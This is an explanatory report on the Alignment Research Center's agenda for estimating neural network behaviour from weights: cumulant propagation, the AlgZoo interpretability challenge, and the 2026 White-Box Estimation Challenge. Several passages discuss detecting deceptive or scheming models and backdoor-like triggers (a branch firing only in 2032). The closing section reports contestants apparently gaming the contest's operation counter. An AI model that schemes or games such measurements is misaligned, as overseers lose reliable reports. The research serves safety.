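| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

Wu and colleagues proved that the factorized algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². This guarantees an advantage of only a factor of n, compared with n² in the table from K = 3 on, because an error slightly below 1/n³ requires K = 4. For larger tolerances, and for the algorithm without factorization, they proved that the running time is at most of order n²/ε², which matches sampling.

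The theorems also require that the number of layers stay fixed while the width grows, and that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The error is an average over random weights, so a few networks could have much larger errors. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to ReLU, but they could not control the expansion well enough to prove it, partly because some of the coefficients for ReLU grow without bound as a neuron's variance approaches zero.

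They also don't expect the full expansion for such functions to converge at any fixed width. Like some series in physics, it should give good approximations when cut off after a few terms, and better ones as the network gets wider, but adding more terms for the same network may eventually make the answer worse. Sampling, by contrast, is slow but approaches the true average of any network if it runs long enough.

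The result is an instance of the matching sampling principle in which the weights are the random context and the estimator needs no advice. Here the mechanistic estimator beats sampling by a factor that grows with the width. ARC had hoped to prove that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling at least slightly. Sampling errors shrink so slowly that the sum of their squares over ever larger budgets is infinite, and ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make this sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reported that this is possible for several kinds of problem, where it amounts to a logarithmic speedup. But an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, had found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the original principle,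 which only requires matching sampling. The large advantage in wide networks must then come from a property particular to them, which according to the theory is the shrinking of the higher cumulants.

### Measurements at width 256

A theorem about ever wider networks with polynomial activations doesn't guarantee anything about a ReLU network of a particular width, so Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs, far more than any of the estimates could use. They repeated this for five sets of random weights. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications.

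At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithm had about a thousandth of sampling's error for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, its error was about 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's, and more than 100 times lower in the best cases. It kept its advantage across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight hidden layers, it became less accurate than sampling when K reached 4.

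They also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, a standard method that spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It was better than ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, which left most of cumulant propagation's advantage intact. Networks with two other activation functions, tanh and GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU), gave similar results to ReLU. This is some evidence that the method doesn't require polynomial activation functions, even though the proof does.

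The poor result at eight layers also fits the theory. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. Going from two hidden layers to eight would then multiply the error by 16 when K = 2 and by 256 when K = 4, while the error of sampling stays the same. The error therefore grows fastest with depth for the high orders, which work well in shallow networks. At a fixed depth, a wider network would restore the advantage, but width has to grow along with depth to keep the error from rising.

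ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows", and it made networks with eight hidden layers the first subject of a public contest. One contestant, pscamillo (2026), reported in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* that the version with K = 2 consistently overestimates the averages in the final layer of these networks. A consistent error may be easier to correct than a random one, but averaging the results for many neurons won't remove it.

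Wu and colleagues believe that an algorithm could avoid sampling without getting less accurate as layers are added, but they don't have one. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width.

### Rare outputs again

The experiment most relevant to ARC's purpose returned to low probability estimation, a problem ARC had first tried on language models. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, which outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3, so they could use an algorithm for estimating averages without much change.

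These probabilities vary widely from neuron to neuron. In a very wide network, the input to a neuron in the last hidden layer has a standard deviation of about 0.9 and a mean that is typically about 1.1 above or below zero. The input exceeds 3 about once in 2,700 runs if the mean is zero, and about once in 500,000 runs if the mean is −1.1. The test used 205 sets of random weights and grouped the probabilities into seven ranges, each covering a factor of ten.

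The algorithm was the factorized version with K = 3, which takes about as many operations as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling does worse on average than always answering zero when the probability is below about one in 5,695.

At probabilities 100 times lower, or about one in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 percent. Sampling with 5,695 runs has a typical error of about 1,000 percent there, and reducing that to 30 percent would take more than six million runs, over 1,000 times as many. By this measure, cumulant propagation had a larger advantage over sampling than it did for ordinary averages in networks with four hidden layers.

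Wu and colleagues included two other methods to find out where the advantage came from. One ran the network to measure the mean and variance of each input to the threshold, then fitted a bell curve with those values. It was much like the weakest method in the language-model experiment. The other also measured the third-order cumulant, which describes how lopsided the distribution is, and used it to correct the bell curve. The correction helped, and calculating the third-order cumulant from the weights was more accurate than measuring it from samples. For the mean and variance, the choice between calculating and measuring made little difference. Most of the bell-curve method's error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

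Cumulant propagation outperformed all the alternatives until the probabilities fell to about one in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than an estimate of zero, probably because a bell curve with a few corrections describes the middle of a distribution well but becomes unreliable far out in the tail. Higher orders or wider networks might lower this limit, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

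The result supports one part of ARC's argument for low probability estimation. The estimator did not need to find an input that triggered the rare output, and its advantage over sampling increased as the output got rarer, down to a limit. But the outputs were rare because they required many small contributions to add up to an unusually large number, and averages, variances and skewness can predict how often that happens. A random network has no branch that activates only in 2032 or on a particular hash. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the method could find such a branch if training had put one there. One in 57 million is also still far from the one in a trillion that might matter for a widely used model.

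### Training without samples

Cumulant propagation is built from smooth formulas, so a program can calculate how the estimate would change if each weight changed slightly, which is all gradient descent needs. Developers could calculate the loss from the weights, instead of estimating it from a batch of examples, and train the network to lower it. ARC calls this mechanistic training, and it would be the last step of its larger plan.

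Wu and colleagues tried it on distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher was a random network with four hidden layers of width 16, and the student had four hidden layers of width 8. Both had 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs.

To estimate it, they treated teacher and student as two halves of one network that receives two copies of the same input. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 then gives the means, variances and covariance of a teacher output A and the matching student output B, and the loss follows from

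E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A,B).

They compared this with ordinary training on random batches of 36 inputs, which used about the same number of operations per step. Each method took 256 steps. The student learned without seeing any inputs, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their accuracy guarantees apply to random weights, and the student's weights become less random with every step. Second, a batch of 36 gives a noisy estimate of the loss that is right on average, so the noise partly cancels over many steps. The mechanistic estimate has no noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction every time, and then the errors add up. This could be a serious problem for ARC's plan, because gradient descent can exploit such errors. The experiment was too small to show how serious, and its networks were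 far narrower than the ones for which the method works best.

More than efficiency, ARC hopes mechanistic training would teach a network to avoid rare, harmful events that ordinary training never samples, perhaps by giving up a little ordinary performance. The distillation experiment did not test this. Someone could test it on a small scale by adding a large penalty for a rare event to the loss and checking whether the trained student avoids that event.

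ARC was also not the first to train a network this way. Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues, who in 2022 passed means and covariances through small networks to train them on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron go back at least to 1999. ARC's contribution was to extend the method to any order and work out how large the errors are in wide random networks.

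### Where the method stops working

Narrow networks are a problem even when they aren't deep. Higher cumulants shrink only as the width grows, so in a narrow network the terms the algorithm drops may matter as much as the ones it keeps. Increasing K can then make the estimate worse. In some of the narrow, deep networks, the mean squared error was more than ten times that of a single run. It is an open question whether any mechanistic method can match sampling at fixed width as the required accuracy increases.

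The savings were also measured in operations, not time. On a modern graphics processor, cumulant propagation still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but in deeper networks it often took longer to reach the same accuracy. ARC had made no serious effort to optimize the program, which spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. It also repeats work, because a table of cumulants stores the same number under each ordering of its indices. Wu and colleagues left these repeated operations out of their counts to show what an efficient program would need. For a full fourth-order table, this reduces the count for the matrix step to about 16 percent of its original value. The adjustment is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but nobody had yet written a program that achieves those savings. An experienced programmer could probably do much of that work without any new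 theory.

The inputs have to follow a distribution with a known formula, such as the bell curve in these tests. The approach might extend to board games, formal mathematics or simulated physical environments, where the rules are known exactly. Wu and colleagues point out that the general hope is bold, because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning from the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. Ordinary text is harder still, because researchers have many examples of what people write but no formula for it.

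The most important limit is that the weights are random. Random weights mix so many small contributions that no single high-order cumulant matters much, so the algorithm can drop almost all of them. But training selects weights for what they do together, so it could make a particular statistical dependence among five or six neurons important to the output. An algorithm that stops at the fourth order would leave it out.

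## Small trained networks that remain unexplained

An example with six neurons shows how training could make cumulant propagation fail. Suppose each neuron outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the sixth always equals the product of the other five. Any five of them are independent, so every cumulant up to the fifth order is the same as for six separate coin flips. The dependence first appears in a sixth-order cumulant. Now suppose a later neuron fires when an odd number of the six are −1. It never fires, because the product of all six is always +1, but an algorithm that stops at the fourth order will estimate that it fires half the time.

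Random weights would almost never produce this arrangement, but training could if it lowered the loss. Tracking every sixth-order cumulant is also infeasible, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 280 trillion of them, counting each ordering separately. The estimator therefore needs advice about which few matter. To learn what such advice might look like, ARC analyzed some very small trained networks by hand.

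### Finding the second-largest number

ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of these networks, for other researchers to study. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights). The networks fall into four families, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 1, 3, 2, 5, that number is 3, which is in the second position.

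The networks in this family are recurrent, meaning that they read the list one number at a time and keep a running memory. The memory h has one entry for each of d neurons and starts at zero. When a number x arrives, the network updates the memory by

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x),

where W_hh and W_hi are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table, W_oh, turns the memory into one score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. With d neurons and n numbers, this takes d² + d + nd weights. The numbers come from a standard bell curve.

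For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how often it is right. Before any analysis, a crude estimate for a network that chooses among ten positions might be 10 percent. The task is to move from that estimate to the true figure by reasoning from the weights.

### Ten parameters by hand

The smallest network ARC describes in detail has two neurons, A and B, and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to an ideal version of this network, in which all ten weights are +1 or −1. At each step, A becomes ReLU(B − A + x) and B becomes ReLU(A − B − x), where x is the number being read. The final score is A − B for the first position and B − A for the second.

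If the numbers are 3 and 5, A is 3 and B is 0 after the first step. After the second step, A is −3 + 5 = 2, and B is still 0 because 3 − 5 is negative. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. The second score minus the first is always 2(x₀ − x₁), which has the right sign, so the ideal network never makes a mistake.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights have different sizes. The difference between its scores is

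Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. If we plot every pair (x₀, x₁) as a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and a₀ and a₁ are constant within each wedge. The network is right when Δ is negative above the diagonal line x₀ = x₁ and positive below it.

Four of the wedges don't contain the diagonal, and in those, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to determine the sign of Δ. For example, in the wedge where both numbers are positive and x₁ is well above x₀, a₁ is larger than a₀. So a₁x₁ is larger than a₀x₀, and Δ is negative, as it should be. The diagonal runs through the other two wedges, where Δ changes sign at a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. This matches the diagonal exactly only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and in the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

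This small difference tilts the network's boundary slightly away from the diagonal and leaves two thin slivers in which it gives the wrong answer. Each sliver is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Pairs of numbers from a standard bell curve are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle:

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

ARC found that the calculated error rate was very close to the measured one. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas running the network on random inputs would take about 13,000 runs on average to find one error.

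### Counting surprise

The estimate is accurate. To judge whether the explanation is also complete, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. A check that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11, because 2,048 is 2^11. The total is the surprise in the checks the explanation required plus any surprise left in the network's performance once the explanation is known.

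For the ten-parameter network, nothing much remains in the second part, since the estimate is nearly exact. ARC counted the checks as follows:

- the signs of all ten weights, for 10 bits
- whether each of the four weights in W_hh was larger or smaller than 1 in size, for 4 bits
- which of a₀ and a₁ was larger in each of the four wedges away from the diagonal, for 4 bits
- the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each, for 22 bits

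The total is 40 bits. The four comparisons in the third line follow from the sizes in the second, so a stricter count would be 36, though the difference doesn't matter here. Testing the network on forty inputs and finding it right every time would also take 40 bits, one for each choice between two positions, but would explain nothing about the next input.

ARC claims full understanding of a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. The idea is that each coincidence adds to the explanation's surprise and also takes optimization to produce. A network with an error rate this low probably needs the two near-equalities, so training probably had to produce them, which should have taken about 40 bits. Nobody has measured the bits of optimization directly, so ARC says only that they plausibly match the total surprise. Training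 can't have selected more bits than the weights contain.

The same method would fail for a much deeper network. ARC essentially checked every region of the input space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. An explanation listing them all would need far more bits than the weights contain, and checking them would take longer than sampling.

### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

The next network ARC studied has four neurons, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. It has 32 parameters and is already deep enough that ARC would not accept a list of every region as an explanation. Instead, ARC looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduce both the computation and the number of separate coincidences an explanation must account for. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation.

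An estimate for one network could be close by luck. To measure the typical error, ARC added random noise to the weights, applied the method to many noisy copies, and averaged the squared errors. By this measure, the method roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the smaller one. ARC used the analysis to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 percent.

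A network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers has 432 parameters, and here ARC got stuck. The network is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC began by looking for groups of neurons that take almost no input from the rest, and found that neurons 2 and 4 form one. Their updates are approximately

neuron 2 ← neuron 2 + neuron 4
neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neuron 4 holds how much the newest number exceeds the largest earlier one, and neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step before. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. The table shows an example with the list 1, 3, 2, 5.

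| Number read | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum (largest so far) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 holds almost the same difference, but its maximum leaves out the number just before the newest. Neuron 1's maximum instead leaves out the number before that. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number in the original list.

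ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It has 22 neurons and is right 99 percent of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons and must do at least part of the computation differently. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, and most of the 11 neurons beyond the five described have dense connections. The descriptions of those five are also only approximate, and the errors matter more in the more complicated neurons.

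This is a respectable result by the usual standards of interpretability, because it identifies a recognizable mechanism, describes it in words and shows that the idea behind it can solve the task. It fails ARC's standard because it doesn't give an adequate estimate of the network's 95.3 percent accuracy. That seems the right judgment for ARC's purposes, since explaining how the network usually succeeds isn't enough to estimate how often it fails, which is 4.7 percent of the time.

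### A challenge with no confirmed solution

ARC has asked other researchers to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and does as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so sampling a thousand runs takes about three million and gives the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to do as well with the same three million multiplications, on average over noisy copies of the network. A test that needs more computation would average over networks trained from different random seeds. ARC has released five others with the same architecture, and a good method should work on those too. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

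As of early December 2026, no solution had been confirmed by ARC or in a published paper. Christiano announced his return in the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*. When asked about its ambitions in the discussion of that post, ARC replied that it could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

One reader replied that an unpublished tool with private code had already done it, and reported an accuracy of 0.953019 for the 432-parameter network, exactly the figure from sampling. A sampled figure contains random error, so an independent calculation of the true accuracy should differ from it slightly. The exact match suggests that the tool may have analyzed the same inputs one by one, which would be another way of running the network.

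Other outsiders have made partial progress in public. One found a simple formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared to predict the values of four neurons well. Another set every input except the two largest to zero and saw accuracy rise to 100 percent, which suggests that the errors come from interference by the smaller numbers. They also found that the network stores positions along a kind of spiral and handles a list differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. When asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, they said they were getting close but still relied on patterns seen in sample runs. A mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns from the weights.

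All of this takes skilled manual work. People rescale neurons, look for weights close to zero, switch off parts of the network, guess what a neuron computes and test the guess. Empirical interpretability researchers do this routinely, and ARC calls its analysis of these networks "relatively traditional mechanistic interpretability". ARC also thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Exceptions include studies of small networks that do modular arithmetic or check whether parentheses balance.

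ARC regards its own hand analysis mainly as preparation. It expects that an adequate estimate for the 432-parameter network would have to combine features like the leave-one-out maxima with the region-by-region checking that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this. A manual explanation of one such network, however good, would help ARC only if some of the steps could be automated. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so fully understanding a language model will presumably require understanding networks like these.

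### Following the network as it learns

ARC hopes to automate explanation by following a network through training. At the beginning, the weights are random, and cumulant propagation works without any advice. Each training step then changes the weights a little, and an explaining algorithm would update the advice to account for the structure that the step added. The algorithm would not have to start from 432 unfamiliar weights, as ARC's researchers did.

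It is unclear how to write that structure down. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected to make the loss low, plus a random part that the existing method could handle. They borrow this division from mathematics, where it has helped in the study of prime numbers. Winer makes a related suggestion based on sophistication, which is the number of bits needed to describe a set in which a given string of bits would be typical. A random string has low sophistication because it is typical of the set of all strings, which is easy to describe, even though writing out the string itself takes many bits. A trained network is very unusual among random networks, but it might be typical of some other distribution, and advice that described that distribution would turn a hard case back into an average one.

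Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights. This program is a complete description of the network, but using it means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked.

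ARC's worry that finished weights could hide their algorithm comes from indistinguishability obfuscation in cryptography. This technique scrambles programs so that two of the same size that always give the same outputs can't be told apart. For example, two programs of the same size might find the second-largest number in a list, one by sorting the list and the other by tracking the two largest numbers seen so far. After scrambling, nobody with a realistic amount of computing could tell which method each one used.

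There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble a network in this way, but ARC wants a method that would work even in the worst case. Winer says ARC therefore considers watching the training necessary for any probe that has to withstand an adversary.

The requirement could be awkward in practice. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its method and took it to a company that no longer trained models from scratch and only refined a base model made years earlier. ARC would have missed most of the training. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC accepted that this could be fatal and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model.

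Even with full access to training, the explaining algorithm has to find explanations about as fast as training produces behaviors. *Returning to ARC* divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can discover a behavior, something like gradient descent can also discover why it works. Christiano puts the chance of that at less than even. An older ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, already described the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple argument that it should be tractable.

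### What should a search for explanations look for?

Matolcsi's greatest fear was about where such a search would spend its effort. A language model given "Barack" continues with "Obama". The full reason includes an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the network, so an explanation has to accept the connection as a brute fact about the training data. But an explanation that may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact is useless, because that observation could hide deception. It is unclear where to draw the line between the two kinds of fact.

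When Matolcsi worked there, ARC hoped to design a score for explanations that would reward the search for explaining important things first, within a limited amount of computation. Matolcsi could not see how to design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but hasn't connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search rewarded for finding it might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't use, and never get to the part of the model that is planning to deceive someone. Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation.

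One idea was to assume a trustworthy but slow catastrophe detector, attach it to the model, and work backward from its output to the parts of the model that mattered. ARC had no concrete way to do this either.

A defender of the agenda answered that gradient descent already solves a problem of this kind. A language model learns which facts to memorize and which to derive from something more general, without being told, because a sensible mixture lowers the loss. A good score for explanations might have the same effect. Matolcsi found this less reassuring than it sounds, because a model in training has to learn only what improves performance, while the search for explanations must reliably uncover scheming even when the scheming contributes nothing to performance.

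ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections. After some discussion, one of its researchers agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts, but still thought it easier to work on explanations in mathematical settings first.

In 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano replied that it now had "much clearer answers to most of these questions". ARC used to think that an explanation could accept some logical facts without a reason, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that this had been alarming, since it was hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should be treated differently. ARC now intends to explain everything that depends only on computation. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen hurts a particular chess program against a particular opponent, and to do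 so more accurately than by spending the same amount of computation on playing games. An explanation may now accept facts without a reason only if they are about data from outside, such as what people write.

Christiano thinks this removes most of the capacity problem. As in the matching sampling principle, the advice would describe all the structure that training put into the network, instead of answering a chosen question. It would leave out the endless unimportant details, and the estimator would work through more of these when it had more computing time.

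ARC would prefer simple facts about outside data, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of a network. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that favors simple hypotheses would not adopt it as a fact about the world. Christiano conceded that some capacity problem remains in deciding which facts about the data to learn, and that ARC was not concentrating on it.

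These answers are more definite than the ones Matolcsi had heard, and they make the agenda easier to refute. ARC no longer needs a rule for what to leave unexplained, because it has promised to explain all the learned structure. Christiano acknowledged that this makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its early steps. The AlgZoo networks are a fair test of that promise. Their inputs follow a known formula and their tasks have exact rules, so they contain no brute facts that could excuse a failure to explain them. Matolcsi, who gave the full agenda almost no chance, wrote that one method able to explain several such networks on different tasks would be extremely impressive, and a reason to hope that it could extend to realistic models.

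## The public contest on random networks

ARC's estimates for random networks get worse as layers are added. In May 2026 it opened a contest to improve them, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. The task is more modest than the AlgZoo challenge, which asks outsiders for something close to a breakthrough. ARC had offered prizes before, but for problems that were either meant mainly to teach or less central to its agenda. This contest offered $150,000 in prizes for work on one of its main problems. AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, hosted it.

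### The task and the meter

Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated every neuron's average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only the estimates for the last layer counted toward the score. The organizers computed the reference answers by running each network on about a billion random inputs. Each program was limited to roughly the computation needed to run the network 65,000 times, which it could use for sampling, calculating from the weights, or both.

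AIcrowd measured computation in operations instead of time, so that faster hardware would give no advantage. Contestants did their arithmetic with flopscope, a library that counts each operation. In Phase 1 they could also compute outside flopscope, but AIcrowd counted the time this took toward their total at an unfavorable rate. In Phase 2 it banned outside computation.

The score was

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

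where C is the number of operations used and B is the budget. Lower is better. Halving the cost was therefore worth as much as halving the error, until a program used less than a tenth of its budget. For plain sampling, the two effects cancel, since twice as many runs halve the error and double the cost. A sampler got about the same score with 6,500 runs as with 65,000.

During each phase, the public leaderboard showed scores on 50 networks. To decide the prizes, AIcrowd planned to rerun up to two entries per team on networks that nobody had seen.

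The contest had three rounds, all in 2026. AIcrowd published the sizes and prizes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), and the revised dates in *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026).

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 28 to mid-June | June 18 to August 10 | August 18 to October 17 |
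| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network (operations) | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

### Why ARC wanted a contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that some of its core problems had reached a stage where people could make progress by improving a well-defined number. Language models were rapidly getting better at such problems, and ARC wanted to learn how to use them. It encouraged contestants to rely on models as much as they liked, though it wasn't sure that anyone could draw general lessons from entries written mostly by machines. ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling at all.

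Some readers would have preferred a contest on trained networks. ARC replied that contestants could then use a lot of compute in advance to fit a predictor to many trained networks, and that this predictor would be hard for a mechanistic method to beat. ARC also said that if no adequate algorithm exists even for random networks, it would rather find out soon and give up the project.

A fifth of the money in each phase went to a separate prize for algorithmic contribution, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC would award it at its discretion to the method that most improved ARC's understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) lists what would count against an entry: heavy reliance on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimization, and indecipherable code optimized by a language model. A clever sampling method could still qualify if it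 was based on an interesting observation about structure. Contestants had to disclose their use of language models and label any unchecked explanations as guesswork.

### Sampling leads Phase 1

By early December 2026, no final ranking or list of prizewinners had turned up for either phase, although one contestant gave November 15 as the date for announcing the winners. The available results come from the public leaderboards and contestants' write-ups. The private ranking could differ, partly because the 50 public networks in Phase 1 were unusually easy. One contestant calculated that only about 1 in 500 random selections would be as easy.

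In the warm-up, the leading entries seemed to combine variants of ARC's third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks that took the cumulants as input. This approach lost its lead on random networks with 32 layers. The most thorough account of what replaced it is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 on the public board.

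The table gives scores in billionths and the ratio to plain sampling. The Phase 2 figures are from around September 10, five weeks before that phase closed.

| Entry | Score (billionths) | Improvement over sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | | |
| Plain sampling | 647 | 1 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | 1,653 | 0.4 |
| Team Puffi, mainly sampling | 91 | 7 |
| Leader at the close, method unpublished | 18 | 35 |
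| **Phase 2** | | |
| Plain sampling | about 1,200 | 1 |
| ARC's covariance propagation | 393 | 3 |
| 504aldo, mechanistic | 5.4 | 220 |
| Leader, method unpublished | 2.7 | 440 |

The best documented entries in Phase 1 improved on sampling mainly by choosing the inputs more carefully. In these networks, doubling an input doubles every output, so a program can account for input length with an exact formula and average only over directions. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, known as a Kerdock design. It consists of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction. Any two directions from different groups have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16, which spreads the set very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an early entry of this type that scored 4.2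 times better than sampling.

Another contestant, kaileh57, then proved that no fixed set of the same size with nonnegative weights could do more than about 0.02 percent better than the full design, by a measure based on infinitely wide networks. The result is respectable mathematics, but ARC can't learn from it how to read a network's weights, because the directions are the same for every network.

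Team Puffi made some use of the weights in its best entry, which it described in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The program calculated the averages in layer 9 with formulas and compared them with the sampled averages there. The difference indicated how unrepresentative the sample was, so the program estimated its effect on the last layer and subtracted three-quarters of that estimate. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the error by about 18 percent, with a plausible range of 8 to 26 percent. The correction used 90 fitted coefficients. Most of the entry's sevenfold advantage over sampling came from other parts of the method.

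The team also entered an estimator that did no sampling. It kept ARC's third-order method but rebuilt the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from at most four patterns of covariance, using algebra borrowed from cosmology. On a set of 30 networks, its error was 77 percent lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm and 48 percent lower than that of the fourth-order version, which needed about 200 times as much computation. ARC had hoped for improvements like this one. But the entry scored 18 times worse than the team's sampling-based program and 2.6 times worse than plain sampling.

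### How far formulas could have gone

One team, trim_qewas, tested whether the formulas could have won. It replaced one quantity inside a mechanistic estimator with its true value and measured how much the score improved. That improvement is an upper limit on what any better estimate of the quantity could achieve. With true averages and covariances at every layer, the score would have been 55. Adding the true third- and fourth-order cumulants of each neuron lowered it to about 8.

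Perfect statistics would have won Phase 1, because AIcrowd removed the top two entries in a final rescoring and the new leader's score was 18. Before that change they would only have tied for second place, which is why jamesrahenry concludes in *predicting a network without running* that formulas as a class lose Phase 1. Perfect statistics were unattainable, and a contestant who trained a network on half a million random networks to predict such statistics did not get close. Still, the measurement suggests that ARC's method was tracking useful quantities and lost because its estimates of them were poor after 32 layers.

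The scoring rule also made formulas look worse than they were. jamesrahenry compared plain sampling with a simple formula-based method across seven depths and five widths, giving both the same amount of computing. Sampling overtook the formulas somewhere below 24 layers at width 64, but only at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about even. But that comparison allowed only about 512 runs, less than 1 percent of the contest's computing budget. The scoring discount for using less computing stopped at 10 percent, so most of the formula-based method's reduction in computing didn't count, and it would have scored roughly ten times worse than sampling.

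The limit on the discount was reasonable, since AIcrowd didn't want inaccurate programs that used very little compute to dominate. ARC's matching sampling principle also requires an estimator to do as well as sampling at every compute budget, so a formula that can't use more compute doesn't satisfy it. The width and depth comparison, which came from an entrant in the middle of the field, is probably more useful to ARC than most of the winning tricks, because ARC's theorems cover only a fixed number of layers.

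### Trouble with the meter

ARC had warned at the start that flopscope was easy to hack. The two entries that AIcrowd removed scored 0.1 and 1.5 billionths, better than any published technique could explain, and other contestants had already argued that they couldn't be genuine. The reason for the removal is not public. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a different kind of suspicious entry. It used exactly the same number of operations on every private network, but the number varied across the public ones, as if it recognized them.

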